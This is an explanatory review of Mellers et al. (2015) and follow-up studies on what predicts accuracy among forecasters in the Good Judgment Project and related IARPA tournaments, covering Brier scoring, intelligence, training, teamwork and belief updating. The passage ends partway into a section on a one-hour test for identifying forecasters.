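# Mellers et al. (2015) on what makes forecasters accurate, and its use in judging forecasts about AI

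## The forecasting tournament and how the study measured accuracy, 2011–2013

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), the psychologist Barbara Mellers and nine co-authors, most of them at the University of Pennsylvania, reported on 743 volunteers who had made more than 150,000 probability forecasts about world politics and economics over two years. They wanted to know what separates accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones. They compared the volunteers' intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness with their training, effort and whether they worked alone or with others, as predictors of accuracy. People who disagree about the pace and dangers of artificial intelligence have since taken an interest in the findings, because they too must decide whose forecasts to believe.

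The volunteers took part in a tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015.

### Why an intelligence agency wanted a tournament

US intelligence failed to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001. It made the opposite error in October 2002, when the National Intelligence Council wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was producing more. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, trace the research program behind the tournament to the shock of the Iraq misjudgment.

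Critics blamed intelligence agencies for inferring too little from the evidence in 2001 and too much in 2002. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argued that such blame teaches an agency only to move its threshold for raising an alarm. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Neither change makes the agency better at telling real threats from imagined ones. An agency has to score its forecasts to find out whether it is improving, but most forecasts were too vague to score. "Quite possible", for example, could mean a 10% chance or a 70% chance. Matheny (2010), in *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, a briefing for prospective contractors, wrote that individual analysts or small groups usually made qualitative forecasts, and that generally nobody quantified how much they disagreed.

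In its call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), IARPA asked research teams for ways to combine many people's judgments into one probability. The teams' combined forecasts had to beat the plain average of a separate group's forecasts by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second and 50% in the third. Mellers and her co-authors present the tournament as a response to a 2011 National Academy of Sciences report that urged agencies to track their accuracy, but IARPA issued its call on June 30, 2010, so the idea predated the report.

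Five university-based groups competed, and the winner was the Good Judgment Project, the University of Pennsylvania team that Mellers led with Philip Tetlock. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the project's best algorithms were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts and beat the other teams by 40%. Those figures are for pooled forecasts that statisticians had weighted and made more extreme. The 2015 study examines the individuals whose forecasts were pooled.

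### What people believed beforehand

Expectations for those individuals were low, largely because of Tetlock's earlier work. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, some reaching five years ahead. The questions included whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Gorbachev. The experts often failed to beat simple statistical models. According to an essay in Cato Unbound, the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a crude rule that always predicted more of the same.

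Tetlock has since qualified the lesson. He had promised his experts anonymity and did not have them compete, so they had little reason to do their best. Tetlock and colleagues note that people often cite the book for more than it was designed to show. Among the experts, "foxes", who drew on many ideas, did better than "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one.

Some scholars went further and argued that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to forecast politics well. Collins (2016), in *Why prediction is pointless*, describes this view as one branch of what Tetlock calls radical skepticism. On this view, an accurate forecast is a lucky match between events and what the forecaster already believed. The view can be tested because it implies that people who do well on one set of questions should do no better than anyone else on the next.

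### Questions, volunteers and random assignment

The first season ran from September 2011 to April 2012 and the second from June 2012 to April 2013. Forecasters received 199 questions across the two seasons. IARPA chose the questions, so the researchers could not pick topics that suited their methods. Most questions had a yes-or-no answer, while others offered three to five outcomes or asked what would happen if another event occurred first. Topics included a North Korean nuclear test and the credit rating of Greek debt. One question asked, "Will there be a significant outbreak of H5N1 in China in ...", and defined "significant" as at least 20 infected people and five casualties to prevent disputes over the answer. Questions stayed open for 2 to 418 days, with an average of 109, and forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed.

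The Good Judgment Project recruited through professional societies, research centers, alumni associations and science blogs. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests. The resulting group was 83% male and 76% American, with an average age of 36, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Forecasters who answered at least 25 questions in a season received $150 for the first season and $250 for the second. Payment did not depend on accuracy, which was recognized only on a leaderboard.

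In year 1 the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to one of nine conditions in a 3 × 3 design that varied their training and how they worked. Some forecasters took a course in probabilistic reasoning, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for errors such as wishful thinking. Others learned to imagine alternative scenarios, and the rest had no training. Within each training group, some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but could see the crowd's forecasts, and some worked in online teams of about 15 who shared news and criticized each other's reasoning. For year 2 the researchers kept the more effective versions and used a 2 × 2 design, in which forecasters had probability training or none and worked in a team or alone. The study excludes a parallel experiment with prediction markets, because traders'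 bets do not yield the same kind of individual accuracy score.

Researchers randomly assigned forecasters to training and to teams, so a difference in accuracy between those groups is good evidence that the training or the team caused it. They could not randomly assign intelligence or political knowledge, so the study can show only that these traits are correlated with accuracy.

The paper sorts its predictors of accuracy into three groups. Dispositional variables are what a forecaster brings to the task, such as intelligence and thinking style. Situational variables are the training and teamwork conditions that the study assigned. Behavioral variables are how often forecasters update their predictions, how long they deliberate and how many questions they try.

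Year 1 began with 1,593 people and year 2 with 943. The analysis covers the 743 who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. The researchers set this rule to get stable estimates of each person's ability. Few people dropped out during a season (7% in the first, 3% in the second), so most of the losses came between seasons. The rule selects people who liked forecasting enough to come back for a second year, so the findings may not apply to people who would have quit.

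### Scoring a forecast

The study measures accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible outcome, take the difference between the probability the forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for an outcome that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Square the differences and add them up. In Mellers and colleagues' example, a forecaster gives 75% to one outcome of a two-outcome question, and that outcome occurs:

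(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125

If the other outcome had occurred, the same forecast would have scored 1.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 2, and a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. Their expected score is 2(*q* − *p*)² + 2*p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on what they report, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse. The second term is the uncertainty that remains if *p* is right.

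Forecasters picked their own questions, so raw Brier scores would favor those who stuck to easy ones. The researchers therefore standardized the scores within each question: they took a person's score, subtracted the average for that question and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores were spread. For example, on an easy question with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a forecaster who scores 0.20 gets a standardized score of +1, which is worse than average. On a hard question with an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.40, a forecaster who scores 0.60 gets −0.5, which is better than average, even though 0.60 is a worse raw score than 0.20.

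Standardized scores compare each forecaster only with others who tried the same question, so an above-average forecaster can still be badly wrong if the whole group is. This matters for any subject on which most forecasters might err in the same direction.

The study uses correlations to relate traits to accuracy. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Lower Brier scores mean greater accuracy, so a trait that goes with accuracy has a negative correlation with the score. A multiple correlation relates several predictors to accuracy at once. The researchers look for the weighted combination of predictors that best matches people's actual scores, and the multiple correlation measures how close the match is, from 0 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in accuracy that the predictors account for, so a multiple correlation of 0.5 would mean they account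 for a quarter of it. Adding a predictor can never lower the multiple correlation in the data used to fit the weights, and the researchers acknowledge that their multiple correlations would be smaller on fresh data.

### Measuring the forecasters

Before each season the volunteers took a battery of tests. The last column of the table gives Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, for each test. It is close to 1 when people who score high on one item of a test also tend to score high on the others, and close to 0 when scores on the items are unrelated.

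| Trait | Test | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, short form: 12 visual pattern puzzles | 0.71 |
| Intelligence | Cognitive Reflection Test: 3 problems with a tempting wrong answer | 0.55 |
| Intelligence | Extension of the Cognitive Reflection Test: 4 more problems | 0.70 |
| Intelligence | Numeracy: 3 items | 0.11 |
| Open-mindedness | Actively open-minded thinking, the habit of weighing evidence against one's own view: 7 statements | 0.65 |
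| Open-mindedness | Need for closure, the wish to settle a matter quickly: 11 statements | 0.55 |
| Open-mindedness | Fox or hedgehog: 1 question about oneself | – |
| Political knowledge | Year 1: 35 true-or-false items on current affairs | 0.53 |
| Political knowledge | Year 2: 50 true-or-false items | 0.64 |

The numeracy test did not distinguish well between forecasters because nearly everyone got the items right. The other tests were adequately reliable at best, and noise in a test tends to pull its correlations with other measures toward zero. A narrow range of ability has a similar effect, and the forecasters were a bright group. They averaged 8.56 out of 12 on the Raven's puzzles, against 7.07 for a sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto, and matched students at MIT on the Cognitive Reflection Test. A weak correlation in this study is therefore poor evidence that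 a trait is unimportant among people in general.

### Skill or luck

The volunteers' average raw Brier score was 0.30. Someone who spread probability evenly over the outcomes of every question would have scored 0.53, a little above 0.5 because some questions had more than two outcomes. That score is easy to beat, since a forecaster could do it just by knowing that governments rarely fall in any given month. The comparison does not show whether the volunteers would have beaten the extrapolation rules that outperformed Tetlock's experts.

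The consistency of forecasters' scores is better evidence that accuracy was not just luck. If it were, a person's standardized scores on different questions would be largely unrelated. Instead, the scores had an internal consistency of 0.88, higher than that of any of the psychological tests. After the first 25 questions had closed, when forecasters had tried about 15 of them on average, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters and followed both groups through the remaining questions. The gap between the groups averaged 0.54 standard deviations and lasted for the full two years. People who did well on one type of question, region or time span also tended to do well on others.

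Some of that lasting gap must come from the conditions people worked in. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, had already shown that teamwork and about 45 minutes of probability training each improved accuracy in both years. In the last week before a question closed, untrained people working alone in year 1 had an average score of 0.31, while trained people in teams averaged 0.19. The benefits remained after the researchers controlled for when people forecast and how often they updated. But trained teams did worse than untrained people working alone, scoring 1.44 against 1.31, on a question about lethal clashes at sea that was settled by a surprise in December 2011, when a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer.

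According to the 2014 paper, the project took the top 2% of forecasters after year 1, 60 people whom it called superforecasters, and put them in five elite teams of 12. Some experts whom the project had consulted beforehand predicted that the "lucky 'supers'" would soon sink back toward the average, but they did not. About 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept their rank in the second, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next, across all forecasters, as 0.65. The superforecasters' record is an imperfect test of skill, because they spent year 2 with unusually stimulating teammates. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a companion paper, calls them "partly discovered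 and partly created".

For the same reason, the 2015 study left the elite teams out of its main analysis, though including them did not change the results. Its correlations describe how ordinary volunteers, though well educated and persistent, differed from one another, and the study did not try to explain what sets superforecasters apart.

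## What predicted accuracy: the results published in 2015

The number of times forecasters revised their predictions was more closely linked to accuracy than anything else Mellers and colleagues measured. The table gives the main correlations with the standardized Brier score. A negative correlation means that forecasters with higher values on a measure tended to be more accurate.

| Predictor | Correlation with standardized Brier score | Randomly assigned? |
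|---|---|---|
| Belief updating (forecasts per question) | −0.49 | No |
| Working in a team | −0.30 | Yes |
| Deliberation time | −0.30 | No |
| Intelligence (tests combined) | −0.22 | No |
| Political knowledge (tests combined) | −0.22 | No |
| Probability training | −0.17 | Yes |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 | No |
| Number of questions attempted | 0.07 (not significant) | No |

Raven's pattern puzzles alone (−0.23) predicted accuracy about as well as the intelligence tests did together. The Cognitive Reflection Test and its extension were weaker predictors, at −0.15 and −0.14.

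Open-mindedness predicted accuracy less well than Tetlock's earlier work on foxes and hedgehogs might have suggested. Need for closure had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.03), and people who described themselves as hedgehogs were slightly less accurate (0.09). The researchers counted only actively open-minded thinking as a significant predictor, but a correlation of 0.09 among 743 people would also be significant at the usual 5% level, so that result is hard to distinguish from the one for hedgehogs.

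### How large the effects are

One way to judge a correlation is to imagine choosing between two forecasters when all you know is which of them scored higher on a test. If test scores and accuracy follow a joint normal distribution, the gap between two people's test scores and the gap between their accuracy have the same correlation, *r*, as the original measures. The chance that both gaps favor the same person is

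1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with *r* taken as positive and the angle in radians. A coin toss would pick the better forecaster 50% of the time. Choosing the more open-minded person raises that to about 53%, and choosing the more intelligent or more knowledgeable one raises it to 57%. Choosing the more frequent updater gives 66%.

The formula does not suit teamwork and training, because a forecaster either had them or did not. If half the forecasters worked in teams, a correlation of −0.30 means that the average team member was about 0.63 standard deviations more accurate than the average person working alone. A randomly chosen team member would then beat a randomly chosen solo forecaster about 67% of the time. The same calculation for training gives about 60%. This may understate the effect of training, because some of the untrained group in year 2 had taken the scenario course in year 1.

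### Combining the predictors

Mellers and colleagues then combined several predictors at a time to see how much of the variation in accuracy each set could account for. The last column of the table gives these shares.

| Predictors used | Multiple correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional: intelligence, knowledge, open-mindedness | 0.31 | 10% |
| Situational: teamwork, training | 0.34 | 12% |
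| Behavioral: updating, deliberation time | 0.54 | 29% |
| Dispositional and situational | 0.45 | 20% |
| Dispositional and behavioral | 0.58 | 34% |
| Situational and behavioral | 0.58 | 34% |
| All three | 0.64 | 41% |

Someone using a model with a multiple correlation of 0.64 would pick the more accurate of two forecasters about 72% of the time. Well over half of the variation in accuracy remains unexplained.

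Dispositional variables alone account for 10% of the variation in accuracy, situational variables alone for 12%, and the two together for 20%, so their shares barely overlap. The overlap is small because people were randomly assigned to work in teams or alone, which gave both groups roughly the same mix of abilities. Behavioral variables overlap more with the dispositional and situational ones. For example, more intelligent people updated their forecasts more, so intelligence and updating account for some of the same variation.

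The researchers compare the three groups of variables to stages in hiring. An employer can test applicants and decide their working conditions, but can observe their work habits only once they are on the job. The behavioral figure of 0.54 comes from habits that the researchers recorded during the same tournament that produced the accuracy scores, so it has limited use for choosing among people who have not yet forecast anything. For new applicants, the relevant figure is 0.31, or 0.45 if the employer also controls training and teamwork.

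The researchers acknowledge that all these figures would be smaller on new data. Overfitting alone should not lower them much. With 590 people and eight predictors, as in their largest regression, the standard correction lowers 0.64 only to about 0.63. Applying the weights to other kinds of people or questions could cause a larger drop. The researchers refit their main model ten times, leaving out a tenth of the questions each time, and then did the same with forecasters. The coefficients stayed significant and similar in size. This shows that no small batch of questions or people drove the results, but the researchers did not report how well the model predicted the accuracy of the people they had left out.

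### Direct and indirect paths to accuracy

To examine how the predictors were related, the researchers built a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions fitted at the same time. A variable can be an outcome in one regression and a predictor in another, so the model can separate a direct association between two variables from an indirect one that runs through another variable.

The model first combines the four intelligence tests into one underlying factor and the two knowledge tests into another. It then predicts updating from intelligence, knowledge and teamwork, and deliberation time from teamwork alone. Finally, it predicts accuracy from all seven variables. Multiplying the coefficients along a path gives the indirect effect. For example, teamwork has a coefficient of 0.12 on updating, and updating has a coefficient of −0.35 on the Brier score, so teamwork's indirect effect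 through updating is 0.12 × −0.35, or about −0.04.

| Predictor | Direct | Through updating | Through deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teamwork | −0.19 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Intelligence | −0.24 | −0.12 | – |
| Political knowledge | −0.16 | −0.11 | – |
| Training | −0.13 | – | – |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.07 | – | – |
| Belief updating | −0.35 | – | – |
| Deliberation time | −0.17 | – | – |

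The intelligence and knowledge rows each use the units of a single test, so their coefficients are not directly comparable with the others, but the proportions within a row are still informative. Updating and deliberation together account for about a third of the association between teamwork and accuracy. Updating alone accounts for about a third of the association for intelligence and two fifths for political knowledge. Training may also have had a small effect through updating, but the researchers left that path out because it did not improve the model's fit.

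Because forecasters were assigned at random, there is good reason to think the overall effects of training and teamwork were causal. The people in the analysis had chosen to stay for two years, which could have unbalanced the groups after assignment. But there is little sign of that in their Raven's scores, which correlated at only 0.02 with training and −0.04 with teamwork.

The researchers did not randomly assign how much forecasters updated or deliberated, so the division into direct and indirect effects assumes that the model's causal arrows point the right way. Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that knowledgeable people may have enjoyed the task more and so put in more effort, or that people who put in more effort may have become more knowledgeable. The second explanation is plausible for the year 2 knowledge test, which returning forecasters took after a full season of following world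 events. The model fits the data well by the usual standards, but a model with some of the arrows reversed might fit just as well.

### What counting updates measures

The researchers measured belief updating as the average number of forecasts a person made on each question. Every revision counted equally, whatever its size and whether or not it moved in the right direction. Forecasters averaged 1.58 forecasts per question, or about one revision for every two questions. Mellers and colleagues had reported in 2014 that superforecasters averaged 7.8 forecasts per question in year 2.

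People who return to a question also have more information. On year 1 questions that stayed open for at least a month, the average Brier score improved from 0.44 in the first week to 0.31 in the last for untrained people working alone, and from 0.35 to 0.19 for trained teams.

Suppose two forecasters each give a 60% chance to an event that later happens. Both forecasts score 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. One forecaster never updates. The other raises the forecast to 90% near the end, when the news has made the event likely, and that forecast scores 0.02. If a person's score on a question is the average over their forecasts, as the methods section describes, the second forecaster scores 0.17 and looks far more accurate, although their initial judgments were identical.

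Mellers and colleagues checked for this by refitting the model to each person's first forecasts only. The effect of updating disappeared, while the other associations remained strong. When they used only the last forecasts, the effect of updating grew.

Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no better than other people's, so their greater accuracy more likely came mainly from returning to questions when more was known than from some general talent that the tests had missed. Returning to questions takes diligence, which many forecasters lacked. According to the 2014 paper, when people declared an outcome 100% certain during the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. The paper attributes the errors to a lack of updating.

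An agency that can watch a situation for months should want forecasters who keep revising. The first-forecast results are more useful to someone who needs a single forecast now about an event years away. In those results, intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork still mattered, but the number of updates did not. The size of the correlation depends on the sample. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review whose first author also worked on the 2015 study, lists a weaker correlation of −0.32 from a different selection of the project's forecasters.

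### Intelligence and practice

Psychologists disagree about how much intelligence matters once people have practiced a skill for a long time. Some think top performers, such as chess grandmasters, have exceptional mental ability. Others, following the psychologist Anders Ericsson, argue that above a fairly high threshold, practice matters more. If practice evens out differences in ability, intelligence should predict accuracy well at the start of a tournament and less well later.

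Mellers and colleagues found that the correlation between Raven's scores and the standardized Brier score weakened from −0.22 on the first 50 questions to −0.10 on the last 50, a statistically significant difference. They got similar results when they compared the first and last 30 or 40 questions. For any two forecasters, the chance that the one with the higher Raven's score was more accurate fell from 57% to 53%.

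The researchers connect the decline to practice, but they did not vary how much practice people had. Everyone moved through the tournament together, so other things changed as practice increased. The last 50 questions differed from the earlier ones, and reasoning may have helped less on them or chance may have mattered more. Some people who had worked alone in year 1 also joined teams in year 2, where brighter colleagues could help them. A stronger test would bring in new forecasters partway through and compare them with experienced ones on the same questions.

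According to the paper's abstract, the best forecasters also viewed forecasting as a skill that required deliberate practice, sustained effort and constant attention to current affairs. The article describes each of its tests, and none included questions about people's views on practice. In the introduction, Mellers et al. reason that accurate forecasters presumably believe ability can grow, and then treat updating, deliberation time and the number of questions attempted as signs of motivation. These measures show how much people did, but someone might update often because they are competitive or enjoy following the news.

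The claim has nevertheless spread. Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds* reported that participants who saw forecasting as a skill requiring practice did better. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, wrote that the most successful forecasters did not believe the ability was innate, again without naming a measure. Tetlock has made a similar claim that "perpetual beta", his term for commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself, is roughly three times as powerful as intelligence in predicting who becomes a superforecaster. AI Impacts looked for the data behind this and found neither a source nor a definition that would make perpetual beta measurable. The nearest result in the 2015 paper is that updating, measured only by the number of forecasts, correlated with accuracy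 a little over twice as strongly as intelligence did.

### Why intelligence probably matters more than the figures suggest

The volunteers were a bright group, which probably weakened the correlation between intelligence and accuracy. Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the more extreme example of a tournament that admits only people with an IQ above 140. IQ would probably correlate little with accuracy in that tournament, because the entrants would hardly differ in IQ, but that wouldn't mean a person of average intelligence would do as well.

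AI Impacts credits the researcher Carl Shulman with pointing out that the link between intelligence and accuracy is almost certainly stronger in the whole population than among the volunteers. A standard formula shows how much difference this could make. If the spread of intelligence in the population is *u* times the spread in the sample, the estimated correlation in the population is

*ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

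With *r* = 0.22 and *u* = 1.5, this comes to about 0.32, and the chance of picking the better of two forecasters rises from 57% to 60%. The value of *u* is only an illustration, because a precise correction would require knowing how widely scores on these tests vary in the general population, and the paper gives no general-population comparison for two of its four intelligence tests.

The same problem may affect political knowledge and open-mindedness. The volunteers averaged 5.91 out of 7 on the open-mindedness questionnaire, which left little room for anyone to score far above the average. Correcting for the reliability of both the questionnaire and the accuracy scores would raise the correlation between them only from 0.10 to about 0.13.

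The near tie between dispositional variables (0.31) and situational variables (0.34) therefore describes this group of volunteers and may not hold elsewhere. Traits would probably count for more in a more varied group, but they may help less in choosing among a handful of distinguished specialists, who could differ even less in intelligence than the volunteers did.

Atanasov and Himmelstein add that correlations depend on how many questions go into the accuracy score. With more questions, luck affects the score less and the correlation with any real predictor rises. The volunteers tried 121 questions on average, so a study that scored people on 30 would probably find weaker correlations even if the same traits mattered just as much.

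### Errors and unclear figures

The published article contains several mistakes that could mislead someone who quotes from it. The most serious is the statement that scores on the political knowledge tests were "highly correlated with forecasting accuracy, r = .59", which would make knowledge the best predictor in the study. In the article's own table of correlations, 0.59 is the correlation between the year 1 and year 2 knowledge tests. The correlations between those tests and the standardized Brier score were −0.18 and −0.20.

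One table gives the average number of questions attempted as 21, but the text gives 121, which must be right because the text also describes it as 61% of the 199 questions. The fox-or-hedgehog results are harder to reconcile. The methods section describes one question with answers from 1 to 5, but the table lists scores from 1.9 to 6, which that question cannot produce. The scores may come from a ten-item version that Atanasov and Himmelstein say the project also used.

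How long people deliberated is also unclear. The text gives an average of 3.60 minutes and the table gives 3.6 seconds, but the researchers had put the times on a logarithmic scale, so the figure may be in neither unit. The typical time was about 37 seconds if 3.6 is the natural logarithm of a number of seconds, and more than an hour if it is the base-10 logarithm. The correlation of −0.30 is the same either way, but a forecaster cannot learn from the article how long to spend on a question.

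## Later studies of forecasting skill and the first use for AI, from 2016

The Good Judgment Project ran for two more seasons after those Mellers and colleagues analyzed in 2015, and IARPA launched a separate tournament in 2017. This let researchers check the findings on new questions and on people who had never forecast under the original volunteers' conditions.

### Training and practice over four years

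*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training experiment through all four seasons. The researchers randomly assigned people to a training module or a control group, and those who returned generally stayed in the same group. They revised the module each year and always intended it to take no more than an hour. Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than the control group in every season.

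| Season | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% (probability course), 11% (scenario course) |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 6 to 11%, which leaves out the result for season 2.

By season 3 the module taught ten principles, six about probabilistic reasoning and four about politics. In season 4 trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used for a forecast. Forecasts that used comparison classes, meaning how often similar events had happened before, had an average score of 0.17, against 0.37 for forecasts with no box ticked. No other principle was significantly associated with better accuracy. Three of the four political principles were not significantly associated with accuracy, and forecasts that used the fourth, "other perspectives",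 were less accurate.

Forecasters chose when to tick a box, so these figures are weak evidence about which principles work. Forecasts tagged "post-mortem analysis" had a very poor average score of 1.04, probably because people do post-mortems after a mistake. Comparison classes could look more useful than they are if people use them mostly when history gives a clear answer. The paper labels the scores as standardized, but every average is well above zero, including the control group's, so they look like raw scores, which aren't adjusted for question difficulty.

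Mellers and colleagues had suggested that practice might explain why intelligence mattered less as the tournament went on. Chang and colleagues used the four-year data to compare returning forecasters with newcomers and found that experience alone brought no significant improvement. In season 2, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both averaged 0.39, while trained veterans averaged 0.34 and trained newcomers 0.35. The veterans had chosen to come back and were probably keener than most, so one would expect them to do better even if they had learned nothing from practice.

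Chang and colleagues reported a benefit from "targeted practice", which they measured as the average number of forecasts per question. The 2015 paper had called the same measure belief updating. The result therefore confirms over four seasons that people who revise more are more accurate, but it does not show that forecasters improve with practice. Chang and colleagues also wrote that targeted practice helped explain the effect of training in three of the four seasons. Their reported tests support this for season 1 and, less clearly, season 3.

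Intelligence, measured by a combined score from three tests, predicted accuracy in all four seasons. Open-mindedness did not predict it significantly in any season.

### The size of each revision

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, asked whether the size of people's revisions matters as well as the number. Earlier laboratory experiments had mixed results. In some, people moved their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, which suggests that good forecasters should make larger changes. In others, people overreacted to vivid or recent news, which suggests that good forecasters should make smaller ones.

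The researchers used more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the four seasons, all made by people who worked without seeing anyone else's. They measured how often each person changed a forecast, how far each change moved the probability, and how often the person re-entered the same number. In their example, a forecaster gives a 25% chance that Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by a certain date. She later confirms the 25%, raises it to 45% and then cuts it to 9%. Her average change is (20 + 36)/2 = 28 percentage points, and one of her four forecasts is a confirmation.

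The most accurate forecasters changed their forecasts often and by small amounts. Less skilled forecasters tended to confirm their first number or to make large, infrequent changes. Frequent updaters scored higher on knowledge and open-mindedness, looked at more information and improved their forecasts over time. People who made small changes scored higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and were more accurate because their first forecasts were better.

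This adds to the 2015 results, in which the number of updates a person made was unrelated to the quality of their first forecast. The size of the updates is related to it. But small updates may be more a result of skill than a cause of it, since someone whose first estimate is about right has little reason to move far from it. A poor forecaster who just made smaller updates would stay close to a bad estimate.

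Training seems to affect how people update their forecasts. The researchers reported in Scientific American that people randomly assigned to training later updated in smaller and more frequent steps than the control group. In their statistical analysis, the smaller steps partly explained the trained group's greater accuracy.

### A second tournament with different people

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) made the most thorough check of the 2015 findings in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*. They used data from IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which three research groups looked for ways to combine human judgment with statistical models. The organizers assigned forecasters to the groups at random, so no group could gain an advantage by recruiting better forecasters.

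The first season ran from March to November 2018, with 188 questions about world affairs. Of the 1,939 volunteers who took a 51-minute set of tests, only 559 went on to forecast. The analysis covers the 326 who made at least five forecasts, who tried 14 questions on average. The second season, from April to November 2019, had 398 questions and 547 forecasters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These workers had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session and tried 55 questions on average. Only 11% had a bachelor's degree, which the Good Judgment Project had required of its applicants.

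The table shows how test scores correlated with accuracy. Here a higher accuracy score is better, so a positive correlation means that people with higher test scores tended to be more accurate.

| Measure | Volunteers, 2018 | Paid workers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Completing number series | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Berlin Numeracy Test | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.20 | – |
| Visual pattern puzzles | 0.15 | – |
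| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Political knowledge | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Overconfidence about political knowledge | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| Education | 0.13 | −0.03 |

Intelligence predicted accuracy in both groups. Among the volunteers, the four intelligence tests together had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, close to the 0.22 in the 2015 study. The correlations were higher among the paid workers, as would be expected if restriction of range had weakened the earlier ones. Another likely reason is that each worker answered about four times as many questions, so luck affected their scores less.

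Open-mindedness correlated with accuracy slightly more strongly than in 2015 among the volunteers, but not at all among the paid workers. The drop is hard to interpret because the questionnaire's internal consistency also fell, from 0.64 to 0.24. The correlation for political knowledge was about half what it was in 2015, but the 15-item quiz for the paid workers had an internal consistency of zero. These results give little reason to rely on either measure when choosing forecasters, but they do not show that open-mindedness and knowledge are useless.

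People also rated their confidence in each quiz answer, and Himmelstein and colleagues measured overconfidence by subtracting the share of answers each person got right from their average confidence. In both seasons, this measure predicted forecasting accuracy slightly better than the number of correct answers did.

### How soon a track record beats a test

An organization that recruits new forecasters has no record of their past accuracy, a difficulty researchers call the cold start problem. Himmelstein and colleagues wanted to know how long psychological tests remain the best predictor of accuracy. They put the questions in the order they closed, scored each forecaster on the first 10, 20, 30 and so on, and used those scores to predict accuracy on later questions.

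Past performance became a better predictor than the tests after only 20 questions had closed. By then the average volunteer in this analysis had made 36 forecasts, and the average paid worker had made nine. "Past performance" here includes both how active and how accurate people were. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts they had made was a better predictor than past accuracy until about 40 questions had closed. Among the paid workers, who all put in similar amounts of work, past accuracy was the better predictor from the start.

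The researchers then fitted their models on one set of questions and tested them on another. The table shows how closely each model's predictions matched people's later accuracy when the researchers scored past accuracy with their most elaborate method.

| Information used | Volunteers, 2018 | Paid workers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological tests only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past performance only | 0.41 | 0.55 |
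| Both | 0.39 | 0.54 |

By the formula used earlier for comparing two forecasters, scores on the tests would identify the more accurate of two people about 57% of the time. Past performance would do so 63% of the time among the volunteers and 69% among the paid workers. Once past performance was known, the test scores did not improve the prediction.

Tests can still help in combining many forecasts. In 2018 a plain average of the crowd's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.271 on the test questions. Giving more weight to people with better test results improved it to 0.239, almost as good as the 0.238 from weighting by past performance. In 2019 weighting by test results improved the score less, from 0.339 to 0.331, while weighting by past performance improved it to 0.324.

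Himmelstein and colleagues caution that their forecasters often had to research topics they knew little about, and that the results might differ in fields where forecasters have expertise. The result is also hard to apply in practice to long-range forecasts. Researchers can use twenty questions that close within months to separate good forecasters from bad ones fairly soon, but with questions about the 2040s they would have to wait until then.

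### A one-hour test

The Forecasting Research Institute, a research organization whose members include Tetlock, has tried to identify good forecasters sooner. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports results from two groups of 170 and 1,194 people. Participants took many reasoning tests and made forecasts of quantities that change over time, in areas such as economics, politics and entertainment.

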